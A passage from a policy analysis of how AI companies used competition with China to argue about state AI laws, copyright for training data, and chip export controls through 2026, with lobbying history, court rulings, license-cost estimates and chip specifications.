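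Anthropic funded the opposing side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without strong federal protections to replace them. The group also supports export controls on AI chips, so it too can appeal to voters who worry about China. Anthropic's gift was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised in 2025.

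### Reverse federalism

The states kept legislating. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, saying that it would have preferred a federal standard but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. The bill was close to the transparency rules Amodei had recommended in June. Newsom signed it later that month. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act to make it much more like SB 53 and signed it in December. Lehane praised her for "harmoniz[ing]" the two laws.

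By May 2026, Lehane was calling this approach "reverse federalism". He told Politico that OpenAI wanted several big states to copy one another and "de facto create a national standard". The technology industry had already done something similar with privacy, securing nearly identical laws in many states while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Lehane said California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, and the open question was "what kind" of regulation they would adopt.

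OpenAI next endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, that went further by requiring outside audits. This surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, who had accused OpenAI of weakening the California and New York laws and had expected it to push for a version without audits. By September, OpenAI was hiring more people to work on state policy, including a former Amazon policy manager for the Northeast and a Republican from Meta for the Southeast (Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*).

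As of December 2026, Congress has not overridden state AI laws. The three main state laws on frontier models stand as follows:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
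| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's and New York's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

OpenAI's change of strategy undercuts its original case. Lehane told Politico that these states were creating "the standards that we originally called for at the federal level", but these laws are binding, and in March 2025 he had asked for a voluntary program. His claim that state laws gave China an advantage would also apply to the Illinois audit requirement, so by that reasoning OpenAI should have opposed the bill. It endorsed the bill instead, which suggests that the company cared more about whether state laws matched one another, and how much they required, than about whether Chinese companies obeyed them.

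### Did the companies influence the administration?

The administration opposed AI regulation before the companies filed their comments, but Trump's January order dealt with federal policies and did not mention state laws. The companies then asked for a single federal standard that would override state laws. By July, the administration had addressed state laws in its Action Plan, and by November Trump was demanding a single federal standard himself.

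The timing is consistent with industry influence but does not prove it. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete that preemption gained real momentum when the request for comments became an industry wish list. Bloomberg Government called the inclusion of the ban in Trump's bill a "stunning demonstration" of the industry's influence. An OSTP spokesperson said the office had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill, although its director, Michael Kratsios, had praised the idea of a ban. Thierer and the House task force had also proposed versions of preemption before Trump returned to office, so Republican officials could have adopted the idea independently of the companies' filings.

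Most likely, the companies helped turn a general dislike of regulation into a specific demand about state laws, and gave officials examples and phrases to defend it with. This influence was real but limited. Even though the president, the relevant committee chairs and most of the large companies supported the measure, Congress in effect refused to pass it three times, counting the Senate vote, the defense bill and the White House's 2026 proposal.

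OpenAI had clearer success in the states, where it used a different argument. Lehane said that Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would cost their states a share of the AI economy. A governor can weigh a safety rule against lost jobs and tax revenue more easily than against a contest between two countries. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered his decisions, but Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act in a way that gave OpenAI much of what it wanted. The company reported spending nearly $140,000 on lobbying in New York in 2025, less than a twentieth of what it spent in Washington.

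## Copyright and training data

When the companies wrote to the White House, writers, artists, music publishers and newspapers were already suing AI developers for copying their work to train models. Authors Alliance (2025), a nonprofit for authors who want their work to reach many readers, put the number of lawsuits at more than 35 by March 2025.

The developers relied mainly on fair use. A judge deciding whether a use is fair considers its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market. The statute does not mention foreign competition, though judges may consider other factors, including public benefit. In February 2025, a month before most companies filed, a federal judge rejected a fair use defense in a case about an AI search engine for lawyers, which gave the developers some reason to worry.

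### OpenAI's argument and its four requests

Lehane argued that America would lose the AI race if its developers lost fair use while Chinese developers kept training on copyrighted work. In his opening letter, he called the problem "copyright arbitrage". He said China gains when democracies fail to protect AI training by statute, as in the United States, or let copyright owners opt out of it, as in the European Union. He wrote that Chinese developers probably had all the same data already, so restricting American developers would do little for the people who created the work. He is right that an American ruling cannot easily stop a company in Hangzhou from copying a novel, but the novelist could still collect money from American developers.

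The public figures fit his guess about equal data, since neither country's developers had an obvious advantage in the amount of text they used. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 on just over 15 trillion.

Lehane asked the government to intervene in important lawsuits and to restrain foreign copyright rules. He also wanted it to assess how much data American firms could get and to open up more of the data it holds or pays for.

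Axios reported that OpenAI wanted the government to codify a right to train on copyrighted work, but OpenAI did not ask for a new law in any of these four requests. It may have preferred to say that fair use already protected it, since asking Congress for the right would imply that it might not have one. Congress could also have written a law that OpenAI liked less.

The request for government data weakens the rest of the argument. Lehane wrote that this data would be particularly important if new copyright rules restricted what companies could use. He was planning for American developers to continue without full fair use, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the race would be over without it.

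He also used China to avoid a question about OpenAI's conduct. When Axios asked what material the company trained on, he said it was "data that is appropriately accessible and available". The interviewer pressed him on whether that included copyrighted work, and he answered that the world could end up with authoritarian AI, under which there would be no copyright or fair use.

### What Google, Meta and Anthropic asked for

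Google made the same request without citing China. It argued that fair use and exceptions for text and data mining (the computer analysis of large collections of text) let developers train on publicly available work "without significantly impacting rightsholders". Copyright owners dispute that claim, and Google cited no evidence for it. Google also wanted privacy laws to exempt publicly available information, because a strict privacy rule could put the same web pages off limits.

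The executive order on fair use that Meta requested would not have settled the lawsuits, because courts decide what the Copyright Act means. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, Sag (2025) told the White House that he saw no way to protect training through executive action and that Congress would have to do it. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, reached this conclusion even though he believes that training is usually fair use. An order could still have directed the Justice Department to support developers in court.

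Anthropic's ten-page policy document argued at length for keeping China behind, but did not mention copyright, fair use or rights to training data. Authors and music publishers were suing Anthropic at the time, and it was arguing in court that its training was fair use, so the omission does not mean it considered the issue unimportant.

Some groups outside the industry agreed with the developers. Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer advocacy group, wanted the government to protect "the rights to read and learn" that make training possible, and argued that this would help keep the AI industry open and competitive. Authors Alliance expected developers to win in court but feared that years of litigation would slow some of them down, so it asked for legislation. This argument about delay is more careful than OpenAI's because it does not depend on developers losing. However, most developers kept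 training models while the lawsuits continued, which weakens the argument.

### What Chinese law says about training data

China's written law does not give developers "unfettered access" to copyrighted work. Article 7 of the Interim Measures, China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services, requires providers to use training data from lawful sources and not to infringe others' intellectual property. China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and AI training is not among them. The written law therefore leaves developers less room than American fair use does.

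Chinese courts have mostly dealt with what models produce. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an image generator liable because its service produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court awarded damages of 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) but refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model itself. Later that year, in another Ultraman case, a court in Hangzhou held a platform liable for helping users make infringing images but took a more tolerant view of training.

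Sag had little doubt that if the Communist Party came to see copyright as an obstacle to AI, Chinese law would change "almost instantaneously", and probably retroactively. He gives no example to support this prediction, but damages of $1,400 would not deter a large developer anyway. Lehane exaggerated when he described Chinese developers' access as unfettered, but he was probably right that copyright does little to slow them. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how much copyright would slow American developers.

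### What licenses would cost

Developers can buy licenses, and OpenAI had already done so. By March 2025 it had deals with the Associated Press, the German publisher Axel Springer and Axios itself. Companies seldom publish their prices, but the press has reported some of them:

| Deal | Material | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp, 2024 | Journalism from The Wall Street Journal and other titles | More than $250 million over five years |
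| Google and Reddit, 2024 | Posts by Reddit's users | About $60 million a year |
| HarperCollins and an AI developer, 2024 | Selected nonfiction books, for three years | $5,000 a book |
| Amazon and The New York Times, 2025 | News articles, recipes and sports coverage | $20 million to $25 million a year |

These prices allow a rough estimate of the cost of licensing. Suppose a developer signed 20 deals as large as News Corp's and ten as large as Reddit's, and licensed 500,000 books at HarperCollins's price. The news would cost $1 billion a year, the online posts $600 million and the books about $830 million, or around $2.4 billion a year in total. Over four years that is just under $10 billion, or 2 percent of the $500 billion Altman gave as the size of Stargate. The estimate may be high, because some of the news deals also cover showing current articles to users.

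The cost of licenses looks larger when compared with a single training run. Meta said in 2024 that training the next generation of models would cost more than $1 billion, so a year of licenses could cost more than twice as much as the computing for one model. A large developer could afford that, but it would be a significant expense.

Anthropic's settlement with authors gives another price, about $3,000 per book. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, a judge approved the $1.5 billion agreement in July 2026. It covers roughly 480,000 books. The payment is for having downloaded pirated copies, and the agreement does not give Anthropic permission to train on the books in future. But the payment did not stop Anthropic from competing, and the company released Claude Mythos Preview after agreeing to pay.

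### The case against licensing

Sag called licensing training data at the scale of a frontier model "a fantasy". He calculated that The New York Times, at a generous estimate of 1.82 million tokens a week, would need about 158,500 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. News deals can supply good text, but not most of a model's training data.

The Anthropic settlement makes his point even more strongly. A book of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens, so 480,000 books contain about 62 billion tokens, or 0.4 percent of Llama 3's training data. At the settlement's rate, all 15 trillion tokens would cost:

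($1.5 billion ÷ 62 billion tokens) × 15 trillion tokens ≈ $360 billion

No developer would pay that much for one model's training data. But most text on the web would sell for less than a published book, and some is free to use because the copyright has expired or the owner allows copying.

The number of copyright owners is a bigger obstacle to licensing training data than the price. Text from the web belongs to millions of people, most of whom have never offered a license and some of whom could not be found. Negotiating with each of them would take longer than the American lead over China. Radio stations solved a similar problem by buying blanket licenses from organizations that represent many songwriters. Developers could do the same with authors and websites, though someone would first have to create organizations to represent them.

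Licensing would also favor rich companies. A startup with 1,000 customers might have to pay as much for a library of books as a company with a billion. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said a 2026 Senate proposal to require permission for training might exempt existing models and so end up "locking in an oligopoly", according to S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026). He added that even those models would be hard to improve if developers could train only on a small and unrepresentative set of works in the public domain.

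The objection that license costs would reduce competition supports OpenAI's China argument less than it seems to, because the American lead over China comes from the largest developers, which can pay for licenses. Having fewer competitors would still be bad for customers and perhaps for innovation.

Sag warned that if American courts rejected fair use, companies would train in countries with friendlier laws, such as Japan, Singapore and Israel, and serve American customers from there. In his view a trained model is usually not a copy of its training data, so companies could even bring the finished model back to the United States. America would lose data centers and jobs, and moving would take time, but an American company training in Japan would still be competing with DeepSeek. Sag's argument therefore gives Washington a reason to protect fair use, but it also undermines Lehane's prediction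 that China would win without it.

The delay depends on what a court forbids. A ruling that required permission for every web page could slow American developers badly, perhaps by more than their lead over China, while one that covered only pirated books or paywalled articles would mostly cost them money. Lehane did not distinguish between these cases and wrote only of companies "left without fair use access".

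### Hollywood and the newspapers

More than 400 people from Hollywood, including Ben Stiller, Mark Ruffalo and Cynthia Erivo, signed a submission asking Trump not to weaken copyright for AI companies. According to Platformer, they argued that the companies could follow the law and negotiate licenses "just as every other industry does". Two newspaper groups published a series of editorials against the companies' requests. The New York Times was already suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

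The letter's argument is strongest for expensive, well-known work. Film studios and newspapers are easy to find and have lawyers who can sign a contract, and OpenAI's own deals show that such licenses are possible. The letter's comparison with other industries is weaker for the rest of the web, since few industries buy small amounts of material from millions of strangers. Both the signatories and the developers have an interest in the outcome.

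Platformer's columnist doubted that this opposition would matter, because Trump had often described both entertainers and journalists as enemies.

### The Copyright Office and the 2025 rulings

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, published an early version of its report on AI training in May 2025. It concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. It considered commercial use of huge numbers of works to produce material that competes with them less likely to qualify than research use, especially if the developer had obtained the works illegally. The office recommended letting the market for licenses develop without government intervention for now.

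The White House dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared. The timing led critics to suspect a connection, but it doesn't prove one. Either way, the report does not bind judges.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled the following month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) explains that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered the training separately from the company's storage of pirated books. He held that training on the books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that keeping millions of pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay for having kept the pirated copies.

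Alsup's ruling gave developers the option of buying ordinary copies of books and scanning them, instead of copying books for free or buying licenses. At $20 each, 500,000 books would cost $10 million, plus scanning. If higher courts agree with him, copyright in books will hardly delay American developers.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not presented enough evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought authors with better evidence would often win. He was particularly concerned about market dilution, in which a model floods the market with new works that compete with the originals without copying them. He also called it "ridiculous" to suggest that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He reasoned that the companies would find a way to pay for the books if they needed them as much as they said.

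Both companies won on training, though for different reasons, and neither judge based his decision on competition with China.

### Trump's remarks and the Action Plan

Trump adopted the companies' argument the next month. In a speech at a technology summit in Washington on July 23, 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, he said that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for every article and book it learned from, and added, "China's not doing it." Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares* quotes his promise in the same speech to win the AI race.

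Like Lehane, he did not address whether developers should pay for some articles, even if paying for every one is impossible. The speech also had no legal effect.

The Action Plan took no position on fair use, and Meta did not get the executive order it sought on copyright. The plan did call for large, high-quality scientific datasets and warned that other countries had moved ahead in collecting such data. This gave the companies part of what they wanted on government data, which the president can provide without Congress or the courts.

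### Federal policy in 2026

The administration put its position in writing in March 2026, in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It said it believes that training on copyrighted material is legal, but it acknowledged arguments to the contrary and advised Congress to leave the decision to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law, which could make licensing much easier. The framework asks for federal datasets in formats suited to AI, as OpenAI and Google had requested. It does not mention China.

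Not all Republicans in Congress agreed. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, had circulated a draft bill stating that training on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) noted that she had not yet introduced it.

On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the combined copyright cases against OpenAI in New York, which include The New York Times's suit. Lehane had asked for this kind of intervention eighteen months earlier. According to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, a 2026 post on the blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, the department argued that training is fair use and that the theory of market dilution is "deeply flawed". The department also described AI as important to national security.

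Albanese (2026) reported in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the department told the judge that requiring "paid licensing" would put American AI companies "at a competitive disadvantage". This claim is weaker than Lehane's and easier to defend, and a judge could accept it and still find that the harm to authors matters more.

Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, thought the Justice Department was mostly right. He noted that the department separated training from any infringing text a model might later produce. Newspapers could then still sue over a chatbot that repeats their articles, even if they could not stop developers from training on them.

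OpenAI had less success with its request to restrain other countries. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) points to Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, which says that developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe should respect European copyright rules wherever they trained the models. That applies to DeepSeek as well as OpenAI. Such a rule is hard to enforce against a model that anyone can download, but it could reduce a Chinese advantage without giving up copyright at home.

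### The law in late 2026

On September 29, 2026, four weeks after the Justice Department's filing, the Third Circuit appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence in the case about the legal search engine. ROSS, a startup, had wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service for lawyers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to frame the questions. The court upheld the trial judge's decision that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of those headnotes.

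ROSS had pointed the court to the Justice Department's position. Thomson Reuters replied that this position did not support ROSS's defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She stressed that ROSS aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. She noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it only returned passages from existing court opinions.

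Mills describes the decision as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a market for licenses exists or is emerging. The judge's summary of the reasons for the decision is narrower and does not include such a rule. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) expected the reasoning to hurt developers of generative models too. A chatbot that answers questions about the news may compete with a newspaper as ROSS competed with Westlaw. But a developer of a general-purpose model can reply that most uses of the model are unrelated to the market for any particular book or article.

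*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported on November 5 that American courts had still not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work. In the 20 months since Lehane's warning, American developers had kept training without a final answer and stayed ahead of China. But no court had taken fair use away from them, so his prediction of what would happen if one did is still untested.

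## Export controls on chips and open model weights

The companies that used the China argument mostly wanted the same things on state laws and copyright, but they disagreed on export controls. Anthropic wanted the US government to allow fewer technology exports, while OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta wanted it to allow more.

In March 2025 the argument over chips was mainly about the Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. Earlier rules already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. The new rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around them by smuggling chips through third countries or renting data centers abroad. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy AI chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. More than 100 other countries,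 including India, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, made up Tier 2, and the rule capped the computing power each could import. Companies had until May 15 to comply.

### What the companies wanted for chips

Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and tighten it. The rule let buyers in Tier 2 countries order fewer than 1,700 of Nvidia's H100s, then a standard chip for training frontier models, without a license. These orders did not count toward the country's cap, and one near the limit cost about $40 million. Anthropic feared that smugglers would use this exemption and asked for a lower limit, though it left the exact number to the government.

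An order of that size is enough to train a serious model. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, told a House committee that DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2,788,000 hours of chip time. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With 1,700 chips, the same run would take

2,788,000 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 1,640 hours

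or about 68 days. Allen stressed that this figure leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came before the final run, so one smuggled order would not have been enough to develop V3 from scratch. Several orders might have been.

Anthropic also wanted countries with a high risk of chip smuggling to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips, which would cost roughly $1.2 billion at the same price. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with America's, take measures against smuggling to China and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

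OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but move many more countries into the top one. Lehane described the potential market as every country except China and its few allies, and wanted Washington to win over as many as possible of those that would prefer to build AI on "democratic rails". Only countries with a history of letting chips leak to China would stay in Tier 2. He also wanted to abolish the caps on computing power for Tier 1 and have allies coordinate bans on Huawei's chips.

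His plan was strict toward China and lenient toward almost every other country, which suited OpenAI because it was looking for customers and data center sites abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi. The Diffusion Rule had put the United Arab Emirates in Tier 2, and the country is a federation of monarchies, so OpenAI evidently interpreted "democratic rails" loosely.

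Google supported the rule's national security goals but thought its effects might be "counterproductive", mainly because of the burden on American cloud companies. To get a general permit to build abroad, an American cloud company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country. Google did agree with Anthropic that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, should get more resources.

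Microsoft had the same commercial problem as Google but put more emphasis on competition with China. In a February 2025 blog post, Brad Smith warned that customers in Tier 2 countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones, as many had done with 5G equipment. He wanted to remove the caps but keep the security standards for data centers.

Anthropic worried that chips would reach China, while Microsoft worried that customers would switch to Chinese suppliers. Both can happen, so the better policy depends on how many chips smugglers move and how many Huawei can supply. The risk Microsoft described looked more distant in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. A Polish or Indian company that could not get Nvidia's chips would therefore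 have had trouble buying many from Huawei, but it would still have had a reason to look for a supplier whose government was less likely to cut it off.

### Why the H20 mattered

Anthropic's most specific request was to control the H20, a chip that Nvidia had introduced in 2024 for sale to China. These sales were legal because the American limits depended on how fast a chip calculates, and Nvidia had made the H20 slow enough to comply. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads from it faster. The table gives approximate figures from Nvidia's specifications, with the later H200 for comparison.

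| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second (16-bit) | 148 trillion | 990 trillion | 990 trillion |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes |
| Memory read per second | 4,000 gigabytes | 3,350 gigabytes | 4,800 gigabytes |

When a developer trains a model on existing text, the chip can process thousands of tokens together each time it reads the model's weights. The chip's calculating speed then limits how fast training runs, and the H20 takes almost seven times as long as the H100.

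Generating text works differently. A model produces one token at a time and has to read its active weights from memory for each one. The fastest a chip can write a single answer is therefore its reading speed divided by the size of those weights. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters, which take up about 37 gigabytes at one byte each:

H100: 3,350 ÷ 37 ≈ 91 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 37 ≈ 108 tokens per second

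This explanation is simplified, because V3 is too large for one chip and companies usually generate many answers at once, which makes calculation speed matter more. But it shows how a chip can generate text well even if it is poorly suited to training.

Text generation became more important with reasoning models such as R1, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many answers to each problem, which takes up much of the computing. Anthropic pointed this out in its filing and called the H20 a "loophole". Its technical case was sound. A limit based on processing speed had made sense when developers spent most of their computing on pretraining, but R1 had just shown that reinforcement learning could produce large gains.

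### Nvidia's reply to Anthropic

Anthropic made a separate submission about the Diffusion Rule on April 30, 2025. It credited Trump's first-term chip controls with helping to establish America's lead and wrote that "the strategic window for export controls is now". In a blog post about the submission, the company said that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters.

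An Nvidia spokesperson told reporters that American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling large, heavy electronics in this way. The spokesperson said China had half of the world's AI researchers and that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Weeks later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure, saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years.

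Nvidia had reason to question Anthropic's examples of chips smuggled in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters. Customs officers had reported both methods, but for ordinary processors and graphics cards, which are much smaller than AI servers. Nvidia's reply did not address commercial-scale smuggling, for which better evidence appeared later. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips.

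Nvidia and Anthropic both had money at stake. China accounted for about $17 billion of Nvidia's sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Anthropic sells no chips, needs many of them and competes with Chinese developers, so a ban on chip sales to China does it little harm and may help it. But commercial interest does not explain everything Anthropic did. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two months later Amodei still compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

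### How the rules changed

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025). This gave Google and Microsoft what they wanted. OpenAI got freer sales to friendly countries but lost the three-tier structure it hoped to keep, and Anthropic lost the rule it wanted to strengthen.

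Anthropic briefly got the restriction it wanted on Nvidia's H20 chip. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration stopped sales of the chip to China in April, then reversed itself three months later. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. The payment did not address Anthropic's concern, because the chips would be just as useful to Chinese developers.

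Officials also cited competition with China as a reason to sell it chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that America should sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them "addicted to the American technology stack". By this reasoning, developers who write software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to help Huawei improve its own. The administration's AI Action Plan, released about a week later, nevertheless called for denying adversaries access to advanced computing power.

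The H200 was a much bigger concession, because it calculates as fast as the H100 and reads memory faster than the H20. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell it to China, with 25 percent going to the United States. Within two weeks Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the bill would make the administration notify Congress before any sale to adversaries of a chip at least as capable as the H20.

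The Commerce Department issued its rule allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that the Chinese buyer had to adopt compliance procedures, such as screening its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Mast told a hearing that China would probably overtake America in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely. His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, Roll Call (2026) reports.

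David Sacks opposed the bill, and he too cited China. He endorsed a post on X that said the bill would handicap Trump's ability to position America "favorably against China", according to ArcaMax. The post blamed "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff and singled out Amodei, according to *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China*. One source in that report thought the campaign against the bill had improved its chances. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also advanced the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop exported chips from being diverted.

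By 2026, Republicans on both sides of the dispute over chip exports were citing competition with China. Mast wanted to withhold chips so that China could not catch up, while Sacks wanted the president to be free to sell them for the sake of America's position. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had asked the government to sell such chips to China, and Lehane's plan would have barred China from American AI altogether.

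### Approved but not delivered

Washington's approval was not enough, because Beijing was reluctant to let the chips in. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The following month, China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company was thought to have an American license for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

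In November, Mast used his authority as chairman under export control law to publish the license records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The administration had approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). That is more than 500 times the size of the order that Anthropic had thought should require a license in a third country. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the committee highlighted four Chinese buyers, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed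 his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Nvidia seems to have delivered far fewer chips. It sold $2.4 billion worth of its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the third quarter, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped shipping them and was leaving them out of its sales forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

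At the end of 2026, American policy on chips for China is much looser than Anthropic wanted, but Nvidia is selling little there. This is a problem for Lutnick's theory, because if Beijing limits imports to protect its own chipmakers, Washington cannot keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia just by offering to sell.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Chip controls are meant to delay Chinese developers. If they work, they fit the argument about competition with China better than most of the companies' other requests, because they affect Chinese developers directly.

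DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Two years later DeepSeek was still short of chips to serve its customers. Rewriting low-level code to get more out of slow chips also takes engineers away from other work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who had no stake in selling chips, said in 2025 that DeepSeek had to spend much of its effort on "infrastructure optimizations that the American labs didn't have to do", according to Benzinga.

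The controls also held back Chinese chipmaking. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received at least one extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2019 if governments had not blocked the sale. These machines print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. With more of them, SMIC could have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. This is an estimate of what might have happened, but the sale was in fact blocked, and SMIC could not simply buy a comparable machine elsewhere.

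The case against export controls rests largely on DeepSeek. Its figures imply that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, assuming chip time costs $2 per hour. Brookings argued that if DeepSeek's low training costs were accurate, the controls had partly backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to find efficient methods. Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but rejected the claim that developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips.

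Once DeepSeek had published its methods, American developers could use them too, on far more chips. Efficient methods are more useful to developers with more computing power, so DeepSeek's discovery does not show that the chip shortage helped China on balance.

DeepSeek is also a poor test of strict controls, because it obtained many of its chips legally. High-Flyer, the investment fund that owns it, bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the controls of October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 to comply with those controls and sold it to China for a year before the US government banned it as well. Critics can fairly say that controls with such gaps do not work well. Anthropic instead asked the government to close the gaps.

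A more serious objection is that the controls could hurt American chipmakers in the long run. *Chips, China, and Choke Points* (2025), a law journal article, argues that the controls are in many ways "actively counterproductive" and risk devastating the American chip industry. Lost sales leave Nvidia with less to spend on research, while Chinese chipmakers gain customers who would otherwise have bought American chips. Cambricon, a partly state-owned chip designer in Beijing, increased its revenue by about 4,300 percent in the first half of 2025, to $403 million, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia sold no H20 chips to China in its second quarter that year.

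Cambricon grew by a large percentage, but the $403 million it earned in six months is less than a fifth of what Nvidia earned from Hopper sales to China in one quarter of 2026. Beijing also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and it limited imports of the H200 after Washington allowed them. The controls probably sped up a policy China would have followed anyway, though it is hard to say by how much.

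Supporters in Congress claim more certainty. After a classified briefing in April 2026, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee (2026) said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened America's advantage, and that China was getting around the controls through smuggling, distillation and remote access to American technology. Outsiders cannot check what officials told the two men, who already favored tighter controls.

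The controls very likely slowed Chinese developers, though they did not stop them from staying within several months of the American frontier. The controls have most clearly limited how many customers those developers can serve and how many experiments they can run. The effect on their best models is harder to measure, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been if Chinese companies could have bought H100s freely from the start.

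### Meta's case for publishing weights

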